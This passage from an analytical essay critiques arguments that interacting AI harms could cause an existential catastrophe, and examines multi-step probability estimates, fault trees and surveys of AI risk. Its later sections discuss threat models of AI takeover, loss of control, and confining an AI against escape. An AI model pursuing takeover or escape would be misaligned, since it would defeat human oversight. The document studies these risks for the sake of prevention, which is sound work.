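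Economists whom Bales cites expect automation to take tasks from workers but also to raise productivity and create new tasks, as the computer created the need for IT support. Bales points out that even if the new work eventually makes up for the old, the transition could be painful while people learn new skills. The call centre figures fit either a temporary disruption or the start of a lasting decline. They come from one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots, and even there the fall is small compared with that in Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

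Bales called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary. They have probably improved a great deal since, because progress has been fastest on software tasks with a clear test of success, and breaking into a computer system is one of these. The same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws, so we can't tell from high scores on hacking tests whether computer systems are becoming less secure overall. Bales cites the WannaCry attack, which cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, a serious loss for a health service but less than 0.01% of Britain's annual economic output. To threaten society, there would have to be many such attacks, or a few that disabled electricity or communications for a long time.

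The gap between ability and effect is even clearer for disinformation. Experiments had found AI-written text about as persuasive as human-written text, but Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little impact on election results. People and older machines also cause accidents, so Bales's argument works only if AI makes accidents worse overall. That could happen if companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, even though it makes more mistakes than people, or if AI makes fewer mistakes but each one brings down a large connected system.

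Across these cases, researchers have found more evidence of dangerous abilities than of large harms. The harms may come later, or obstacles may be preventing them, such as the difficulty of laboratory work or voters' indifference to what they read. Bales's argument requires several harms to occur despite such obstacles, and he doesn't examine the obstacles one by one.

### How one harm makes another worse

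INTERACTION is true only if the harms together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales mentions a few interactions between particular pairs of harms. For example, hackers could steal the knowledge needed to make an AI-designed weapon, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. But he relies mostly on a general mechanism. Some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with problems of any kind, so every other harm then does more damage.

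Harms that merely strike at the same time don't satisfy this claim. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the events are related:

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

L₁ and L₂ are the losses from two harms, and E stands for expected value. Suppose a cyberattack and a disease outbreak each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each would cause a loss of 100 units on its own. The table gives the expected yearly loss in four cases.

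| Cost if both happen | The two are independent | The two always happen together |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no interaction) | 20 | 20 |
| 300 (each makes the other worse) | 21 | 30 |

If the two harms don't interact, the expected loss is 20 whether they strike independently or together. If each makes the other worse but they strike independently, the expected loss barely rises, because both strike in only one year out of a hundred. If they make each other worse and strike together, it rises by half. Striking together also raises the chance of the worst year from 1% to 10%, even if the average loss stays the same, and a catastrophe is more likely to begin in the worst year than in an average one.

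AI could plausibly make harms coincide. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on a few models, one flaw could disable many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. In other cases, failure spreads from one system to another, as when a blackout shuts down the phone network. Bales's mechanism is a kind of spread that is easy to overlook, in which two harms have no direct connection but draw on the same limited money, expertise and public patience.

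He describes four ways AI could reduce society's capacity, one of which is through inequality and unemployment. Drawing on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that rising inequality drives more people to seek a place in the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to share the elite's power. Many fail, and some try to overthrow the system that excluded them, with support from a population that already feels alienated. This can lead to chronic unrest or attempted coups, which leave the state less able to govern. The mechanism has historical support, although Turchin differs from Acemoglu and Johnson on many details. The argument still lacks evidence that AI will increase inequality enough to trigger this mechanism.

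Responding to one AI harm can also leave companies, regulators and emergency services without enough people and money to deal with another. Bales cites the strain on British hospitals during the pandemic and research on disaster fatigue, including a case study of communities in the Blue Mountains of Australia, which suggests that repeated disasters can wear down people's resilience. This is probably the best supported of his four routes, because the same limits apply whatever causes the disaster. But it requires AI harms on the scale of a pandemic or a series of bushfires, and so far there haven't been any.

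Bales's argument about elite inaction is that money buys protection. A person who can use a private hospital worries less when an accident closes a public one, and a gated community keeps out some of the violence that social conflict causes. The people with the most power to act would then have the least reason to. Jared Diamond has argued that such insulation contributed to the collapse of past societies. Bales's argument seems less convincing for some modern harms. Private hospitals need electricity and supplies, and rich people own shares in the companies that a cyberattack would ruin, so they would have strong reasons to protect at least the systems they depend on.

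The last route is through damage to shared knowledge. Disinformation can make people believe false things and distrust accurate sources. If AI is changing society quickly at the same time, even careful people may struggle to stay informed, and groups that believe different things will find it hard to agree on what is wrong or what to do. Evidence that AI can write persuasive text supports only the first step of this route, and nobody has shown that such text has prevented a country from responding to a crisis.

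Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a more abstract argument that divides a catastrophe into stages. First, a disturbance affects one part of a system. Its effects spread through connections to other parts. They then grow in a cascade, either because one system's errors feed into the next or because the effects circle back to where they started. Finally, the system crosses a threshold, beyond which a small further push changes its behaviour abruptly, as when a glass under increasing pressure shatters.

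She illustrates the stages with the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her version of 2040, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into rival blocs centred on the United States and China. When the cyberattack hits the power grids, financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of fake videos and targeted lies have left people too distrustful to cooperate on repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

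Some of these links have good support. Blackouts spread through electrical grids when the failure of one station overloads others, and Kasirzadeh cites a mathematical model of how such overloads spread through a network. She also cites automated trading, where a small error can trigger a chain of responses. Researchers can count the connections in these technical networks and often reconstruct a failure afterwards. Nobody has a comparable map of how lost trust leads to slower repairs, or how slower repairs lead to war. Kasirzadeh herself says researchers still have to build models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data and experiments.

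Lawrence and colleagues, who study polycrises in general, distinguish three ways crises in different systems can become connected. A common stress can weaken several systems at once, a crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, and systems can feed back on each other. They also separate slow stresses, which build up over years, from the fast events that trigger a crisis. Of the two AI models, Bales's concentrates on slow stresses and mostly leaves the trigger open, while Kasirzadeh's adds a specific trigger, which makes it easier to picture but also less likely to come true in detail.

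Feedback could make the combined harm very large, but only under certain conditions. Bales gives the example of disinformation that disrupts society and causes unemployment, which increases alienation, which makes people more susceptible to disinformation. Suppose each unit of harm produces r further units in the next round. The total is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1

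If r is 0.5, feedback doubles the original harm. If r is 0.9, the total is ten times as large, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. If r reaches 1, the harm grows without limit in this simple model, though in a real crisis there would eventually be nothing left to damage. These figures show why Bales says that loops are especially worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all. The total depends heavily on the exact value of r, which nobody has measured for any of his loops. A moderate amount of interaction seems likely, but it is therefore still a guess that the total harm would be "much greater".

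### From a severe crisis to a permanent loss

Bales discusses three main routes in support of CATASTROPHE: extreme concentration of power, systemic loss of control, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is already weak. He mentions two more in a footnote: a weakened society might be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, or somebody might use a new AI-designed weapon deadlier than nuclear arms.

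Sienicki and Sienicki set out two sequences that help in checking these routes. Where a disaster comes first, the sequence runs:

AI-related hazard → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed preservation or recovery → existential outcome

Where people lose influence gradually, without any disaster, it runs:

transfer of important decisions → erosion of human influence → loss of realistic ways to restore it → permanent disempowerment

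Kasirzadeh's scenario follows the disaster sequence. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a collapse in one region can quickly become global. She gives COVID-19 as an example. This explains how a disaster could spread, but not why survivors would never rebuild. The pandemic spread around the world, and the world recovered. Connections can even speed up recovery when less damaged regions send food, equipment and skilled people. For the collapse to be irreversible, something would have to keep preventing recovery for centuries, and nothing in her scenario clearly would.

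Extinction would need still more explanation. People live in many different places and conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a financial collapse nor even an unprecedented global disaster automatically kills everyone. Bales largely avoids this problem because most people survive in his first two routes.

#### Extreme concentration of power

In this route, a few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI. Autonomous armies and surveillance give autocrats unprecedented power. Disinformation and a reduced ability to coordinate make it harder for other institutions to stop this concentration of power, for example by breaking up monopolies. Those with the best access to AI then use it to gain still more. Bales imagines totalitarian states, monopolistic corporations with vast political power, or a few nations that hold almost all geopolitical power. He argues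 from the closest historical precedents that widespread suffering could easily follow.

The precedents are good evidence that concentrated power causes suffering, but poor evidence that it can become permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen to foreign armies, popular revolts and quarrels over the succession, and others have softened after a ruler's death. AI could weaken some of these obstacles. A ruler with autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and constant surveillance could expose a revolt before it started. It is less clear how AI would end rivalry within the elite or between states. Sienicki and Sienicki say that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that a full argument must explain why the available means of correction fail. Bales shows only that they might weaken, and he writes that concentration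 "might persist for a long time", which falls short of permanence.

This route is also in some tension with INTERACTION, in which AI harms leave states too weak to respond, because here AI makes at least some states stronger than any before them. Bales notices this and suggests that some states might weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state might fall to an authoritarian coup and then become powerful. Either could happen, but the step from coup to powerful state needs its own support, because a group that seizes a failing state also inherits its exhausted institutions.

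#### Systemic loss of control

In this scenario, AI becomes better, cheaper or faster than people at more and more tasks, and groups that refuse to use it lose out to groups that use it. Eventually the most powerful organisations hand most important decisions to AI systems, without anyone needing to seize power. Bales gives two reasons why the results could be bad even if the systems work well. Many would serve the narrow interests of one group and might waste resources on conflict with others. They might also prioritise targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, over things that are harder to measure, such as wellbeing.

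People already pursue GDP growth and fight over narrow interests, so Bales has to explain what AI would add. One of his reasons comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. The losses can also reinforce one another. People who no longer earn wages have less economic power, and so less influence on the laws that might protect their incomes.

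The first transition in the gradual sequence has begun in a limited way. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, AI systems already do a substantial part of some important work. But METR's tests suggest that models are still weaker at the judgement needed to decide what work to do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep the right to make decisions, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Bales expects all of these to weaken. Elites may profit from the situation, any group that stops using AI may fall behind its competitors, and people may lose the skills needed to take over again.

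This is the most detailed account of persistence in Bales's paper, because it identifies pressures that would continue after the change. Competition could still end if governments agreed to limit it, as they have sometimes done with weapons, but a society with less ability to coordinate would find that harder. Bales concedes, though, that systemic loss of control could lead to catastrophe without any polycrisis. Interacting harms make this route more likely and more worrying, but evidence for it is only partly evidence for the polycrisis model as a whole.

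#### Takeover in a weakened society

The usual argument for an AI takeover requires systems that are eager enough to seize power and able to do it. Bales thinks a polycrisis lowers both requirements. If a few powerful organisations have already given their AI systems great authority, those systems have less left to seize, and an attempt is less risky for them. A society that can't agree on what is happening is also less likely to recognise the attempt and stop it. He mentions, as a historical parallel, the view that the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power in the south was concentrated and a single strike could capture much of it.

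A successful takeover would explain why a catastrophe would be permanent better than the other routes do, since humans who were extinct or completely powerless couldn't reverse it. It is harder to show that AI systems would attempt a takeover. Bales says he offers no independent argument that they would and only strengthens existing ones. If a reader thinks AI systems will never seek power in this way, society's fragility gives them no reason to change their mind. Readers who already give takeover some probability should perhaps raise it, although people living through an AI polycrisis might also become more suspicious of AI. Bales doubts that the extra caution would make up for the loss of capacity.

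#### Why permanence is the weakest point

The last step is the weakest because none of the evidence for the earlier steps supports it. A worse harm or a stronger feedback makes a severe crisis more likely, but severity alone doesn't establish whether people can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a failure to recover by a particular date wouldn't prove that the loss is permanent. A historian writing a century into an AI dictatorship would still need a reason to believe that nothing could end it. Each of Bales's routes supplies part of such a reason. Loss of control has the best account of what would keep the new situation in place. Takeover has the clearest irreversible ending, but it depends on motives that his starting assumptions partly exclude.

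Researchers can study what has made past losses reversible, though they can't observe permanence itself. They could examine whether armies that rely on autonomous weapons can still refuse an illegal order. They could also have a hospital or government department run for a week without its AI systems to see whether the staff still know how. If such means of correction kept working as AI spread, Bales's first two routes would become less plausible. If they failed one after another, that would be evidence specifically for his last step.

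## How plausible steps combine into a probability

A chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of ten steps has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all ten hold is about 35%. Bales assesses his claims one at a time and never multiplies their probabilities, so a reader could find every claim plausible and still think a polycrisis catastrophe very unlikely.

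### A worked example

Bales gives no probabilities, so the figures in this table are illustrative. They follow only the general pattern of the evidence, which is strongest for HARMS and weakest for CATASTROPHE.

| Step | Probability if all earlier steps hold | Probability that every step so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bales's assumptions about the future | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HARMS | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| INTERACTION | 0.4 | 0.16 |
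| CATASTROPHE | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The combined probability is 0.8%, or 1 in 125. Making HARMS certain would raise it only to 1%, but a reader who gave CATASTROPHE a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.05 would get 3.2%.

If these inputs are right, 0.8% is a lower bound on the total probability of existential catastrophe from AI, because it covers only futures in which all four steps hold. There is an 84% probability that at least one of the first three fails, perhaps because AI advances too fast for institutions to follow or because somebody builds an insatiable agent. Some of those futures may also end in catastrophe, which would raise the total. If 1% of them did, the total would be about 1.6%. But the bound depends on the inputs, and a reader who gives CATASTROPHE a probability of 0.001 gets a bound of 0.016%.

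The 0.8% also includes futures in which the same harms would have ruined humanity without interacting, so it isn't the amount of risk that a polycrisis adds. In a footnote, Bales considers requiring that the interactions make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, but he settles for a weaker claim. Suppose the harms would ruin humanity 5% of the time if they interact and 3% of the time if they don't. The interactions then add two percentage points in 16% of futures, or about 0.3 percentage points overall.

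### Steps that depend on one another

Each probability in the chain has to assume that the earlier steps have come true. People who estimate the steps separately can easily forget this. Under Bales's assumptions, the overall probability of INTERACTION is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, since harms that never occur can't interact. The overall probability that the interacting harms then cause a catastrophe is 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.016. Someone who multiplied these overall figures would get:

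0.5 × 0.8 × 0.32 × 0.016 ≈ 0.002

That is about a quarter of the right answer, because it counts the doubt about HARMS three times and the doubt about INTERACTION twice.

Ignoring dependence can also make the answer too high. Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. The events that made HARMS true would then make INTERACTION less likely. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives nuclear power as a precedent, since well-known accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less of it.

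When we know the overall probability of each event but not how the events are related, we can only put limits on the probability that they all happen. For two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The probability that two events both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one, or zero if that result is negative. If each event has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.36, which is right only if the events are independent.

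### Several routes to the same end

Alternative routes to catastrophe raise the probability. The probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe is at least that of the most probable route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities. For three routes with a probability of 0.02 each, it is 0.02 if they always occur together, about 0.059 if they are independent, and 0.06 if no two ever occur together. If each of Bales's three routes has a probability of 0.02 once harms have interacted, the probability of the whole chain is between 0.3% and 1%.

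It isn't clear how much his routes overlap. A company might take over a country and later lose control to its own AI systems, which would put that future in two routes. But a world can't be permanently ruled by both a few people and AI. Adding the three probabilities is therefore roughly right if we sort futures by how they end, but it could involve a lot of double counting if we sort them by what happens along the way. An estimate has to use one method throughout.

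Overlap also affects how much a safeguard reduces the total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that we have to look at alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about the total. A ban on autonomous weapons might prevent one kind of dictatorship and leave the others possible. Fixing a weakness common to all three routes, such as a government's failure to notice and correct mistakes, could reduce the total much more.

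### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to combine probabilities of this kind, for example when assessing nuclear power plants. A fault tree has a failure at the top and branches downwards into its possible causes. An AND gate means the failure requires all the causes below it, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world, and uses that power destructively. The tree joins six main conditions with AND gates. Such an AI must be possible, somebody must build the first version, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.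 OR gates lower in the tree mark alternative ways to meet a condition. For example, the first version could be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain.

Barrett and Baum were unsure whether some gates in their fault tree should be AND or OR. For example, developers might make an AI's goals safe before they launch it or while it is improving itself. If either safeguard is enough, a disaster requires both to fail, which calls for an AND gate. If safety requires both, one failure is enough for a disaster, which calls for an OR gate. If each safeguard has an independent 30% chance of failing, the AND gate gives a 9% probability of failure and the OR gate gives 51%. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each version. If the two versions are equally likely, the overall probability of failure is 30%.

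They put no numbers in the tree themselves. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, did so for a dispute between two AI theorists, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. They set three of the six conditions to 1 for convenience and chose values for the other three to represent each man's arguments:

- Bostrom: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51
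- Goertzel: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

They weighted each argument by how convincing they found it and got a probability of about 0.25. They warn that this is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and that they put little effort into choosing the numbers, which are meant to illustrate the method.

The result even depends on how the two men's views are averaged. Giving them equal weight on each condition produces 0.26. This assumes the three disputes are independent, so that Bostrom being right about one doesn't change the chance that he is right about the others. If one of the men is right about all three, we should average their final probabilities instead, which gives about 0.31.

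A fault tree would suit Bales's argument less well. In an ordinary fault tree, each cause either happens or doesn't and can affect only the events above it, whereas the harms Bales describes come in degrees and can feed back on one another. An analyst could draw a new tree for each year, so that disinformation in one year affected unemployment in the next, but would then need a probability for every link in every year.

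### An estimate for power-seeking AI

The best-known multi-step estimate of existential risk from AI is Carlsmith's, which concerns power-seeking AI. Carlsmith split this threat model into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term predictions, to assess the same claims. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers.

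| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
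| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high probabilities for the six claims, the overall probability ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall probability to more than 10%. The superforecasters' answers changed his view somewhat, but not heavily, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive.

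The superforecasters gave the first three claims higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. As Carlsmith notes, the last claim is largely a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, their product would have been 0.5%. CATASTROPHE in Bales's argument has the same problem, because people who expect the same future may disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

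Carlsmith's 2021 estimate now looks out of date. Public AI models can complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than 24 hours, so his first claim deserves a probability well above 65%. Changing it to 95% would raise the product from about 5% to 7.5%. But the other five probabilities depend on the first claim, so they need revising too. If very capable AI arrives in the 2020s rather than the 2060s, people will have had less time to learn how to make it safe, and there will be more time before 2070 for something to go wrong.

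Even an updated version of Carlsmith's estimate would not give the probability of a polycrisis catastrophe. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which is Bales's first route. He also leaves out catastrophes from AI that has the wrong goals but doesn't seek power, which probably excludes much of Bales's second route.

### Errors in both directions

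Some critics think that estimates with many steps come out too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith lists several reasons why this could happen. People struggle to imagine that all the earlier claims have come true, so they treat the claims as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give five near-certain claims a combined probability of at most 59%. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the claims is false, as in the worked example. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for this last reason.

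The superforecasters' answers seem to support the critics. Their overall probability that all six claims are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians. But medians don't multiply neatly. Suppose three forecasters give two steps these probabilities:

| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
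| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 0.04, less than half the median forecaster's own answer, even though nobody made a mistake. Some of the superforecasters' gap could have arisen in the same way.

One remedy is to use fewer steps. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately made his numbers consistent between versions, so this isn't an independent check. He also warns that condensing an argument into a few claims can hide how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true.

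Detailed stories can push estimates too high. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the story easier to believe because it gives a reason for the suspension. People make the error less often when they picture how many cases out of a hundred fit each description, but that is hard to do for an event that can happen only once.

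Listing alternatives can have a similar effect. In experiments that Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other participants estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Dividing an event into alternative routes therefore tends to raise the estimate, while dividing it into successive steps tends to lower it. Bales's argument does both, so it is hard to predict whether it would make a reader's estimate too high or too low.

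Kasirzadeh's story about 2040 particularly invites the conjunction fallacy because each crisis in it seems to explain the next. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own scenario, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go." He suspects that such visions are usually wrong.

It helps to estimate the probability both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, then look into any difference. A reader whose steps multiply to 0.8% but whose direct estimate is 5% may have set the step probabilities too low or found the story too convincing. The direct estimate may also include catastrophes that don't follow those steps.

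### What surveys ask

Surveys avoid multiplying the probabilities of separate steps by asking directly for the probability of the outcome. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated global risks. The median specialist gave a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. The participants were supposed to debate their forecasts, but one of them commented under Carlsmith's post that their subgroup hardly argued. The gap between the groups may therefore be weak evidence about whether a serious debate could close it.

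Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the researchers seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy, though different people answered the two questions.

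Neither survey measures the risk of a polycrisis catastrophe. Questions about extinction leave out most of the futures that worry Bales, in which people survive but lose power. The question about permanent disempowerment includes those futures but doesn't separate gradual or interacting harms from a sudden takeover. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how concerned they were about scenarios such as disinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. They asked about each one separately, so the answers are useful evidence about individual harms but not about how those harms interact.

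In another study, people sceptical about existential risk from AI estimated it at 0.1%, while people concerned about it estimated it at 25%. Lohn quotes a finding that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful. This may explain part of the gap, and it suggests that the two groups might disagree about Bales's conclusion even if they agreed about each of his claims.

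### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, such as astronomers have for the paths of asteroids. Estimates of existential risk from AI have neither, so they rest on personal judgement.

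A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because hardly any of those questions concerned events this rare. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unusual events a 1% probability and another gives each 0.1%. The most likely result is that none of the events happens, whichever forecaster is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the existential risk turned out to be negligible.

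There are good replies, though none makes the numbers accurate. Carlsmith argues that a rough number communicates more than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes disagreements easier to pursue. For example, the table of his estimates shows that he and the superforecasters differ mainly about whether people would contain the damage. Policymakers also can't avoid judging a risk by refusing to state a probability, because a government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were too small or too hard to reduce to be worth the money.

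A model can also help with a decision when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. Baum and colleagues discuss confining an AI so that it can't exchange information with the outside world. Confinement makes it harder for the AI to escape, but it may also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose it reduces the probability of escape from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.6. The product rises from 0.20 to 0.24, so confinement increases the total risk whatever the probabilities of the other conditions are, provided that it doesn't change them. The decision still depends on estimates of how confinement changes these two probabilities, but it doesn't require knowing the total risk.

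Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of the total probability seems right. Nobody should choose between two policies because one estimate of existential risk is 3% and another is 5%. Their objection is weaker against using numbers to check whether an argument is consistent or to find the step that matters most.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Imprecise probabilities, the ranges that Glette-Iversen and colleagues recommend, are a middle course between giving one number and giving none. The range for each step is wide where the evidence is poor, and it doesn't imply that the middle is more likely than the ends. These ranges for Bales's argument are again only illustrative:

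| Step, if all earlier steps hold | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| HARMS | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| INTERACTION | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| CATASTROPHE | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 |
| All four | 0.0002 | 0.047 | about 220 |

The result runs from 0.02% to 4.7%, a range that reflects what we know more accurately than the single figure of 0.8%. Research that settled HARMS completely would barely narrow this range, but research that halved the uncertainty about CATASTROPHE, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 10, would halve the uncertainty factor for the whole chain.

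Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a related method that separates evidence from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know of one star among six sides. The evidence that a roll will show a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is therefore 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so what he calls Plausibility is 4/6. The difference comes entirely from the three unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

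The same probability can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. Someone who gives catastrophe a 25% probability might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25, or might know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. The sceptics and the concerned group could even have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

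High Plausibility in this technical sense is easy to achieve, because it requires only a lack of evidence against something. An AI catastrophe that nobody had studied would have a Plausibility of 1. Ignorance also keeps a possibility open under Shackle's degrees of surprise.

Combining experts' opinions is difficult with this method. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of about 4% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that such rules can produce paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but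 also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

Ranges have a weakness too, because someone has to choose the ends. An analyst who sets the lowest probability of CATASTROPHE at 0.005 has as little data for that figure as for any other, and a critic could reasonably insist on 0.00005.

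## What follows from looking only at how things go wrong

Any estimate of the probability of a polycrisis catastrophe, even a wide range, has to allow for the ways in which AI could help prevent one. Bales says openly that he sets most of these aside. He mentions several in passing, mainly in footnotes:

- AI might strengthen cyber defence more than cyberattack, and might help people spot phishing emails.
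- Language models might help to detect and counter disinformation.
- AI in infrastructure and government might make states more capable.
- Dramatic accidents might prompt careful regulation, which would reduce other harms.

He is less one-sided about jobs, where he explains how AI could create work as well as destroy it. Some of his evidence of harm also shows a benefit. To show that AI can write persuasive text, he cites a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

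He omits these because he wants to understand the scenarios in which AI goes most severely wrong, and he expects harmful effects to dominate in those. That is almost true by definition, because a scenario in which the defences worked wouldn't be among the worst. But we can't infer from it how often the defences would work. Investigators who studied only fatal house fires would find very few smoke alarms that had woken people in time, but they couldn't work out from that how often alarms save lives.

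Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospital computers, and 10% succeed. AI then triples the number of attempts. If the success rate stays at 10%, successful attacks rise from 100 to 300. If AI also helps the defenders and the success rate drops to 2%, successful attacks fall to 60. Someone who studied only what AI does for attackers couldn't tell these two futures apart.

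The most important omission is probably that AI could increase state capacity. If AI adds more capacity than its harms use up, Bales's main argument for INTERACTION supports the opposite conclusion, that each harm does less damage than it would alone. Feedback makes this difference larger. If better-equipped institutions cut the share of harm that each round passes on to the next from 90% to 60%, the total falls from ten times the original harm to 2.5 times.

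Including the benefits he leaves out wouldn't weaken his case at every step, though, because some of them might add to the risk of catastrophe through concentrated power. A more capable state can also repress people more effectively, and software that finds disinformation could also find dissidents.

A one-sided analysis can show that a route to catastrophe exists, how bad the result would be, and which safeguards would have to fail. It can't show how probable the route is. It also can't justify restricting AI, since a restriction might take tools away from defenders too. Bales concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that evaluating his model requires evaluating the claim that AI's benefits won't prevent the harms. He considers that claim plausible enough to explore but says he has no space to discuss it. It is in effect a fourth claim in his argument, and he offers no evidence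 for it.

### The comparison with space missions

Bales's comparison with NASA's study of mission failures holds in one important respect. Engineers can list the ways a rocket could explode without being accused of ignoring how it could fly, because the list isn't a forecast and the rest of the mission plan describes success.

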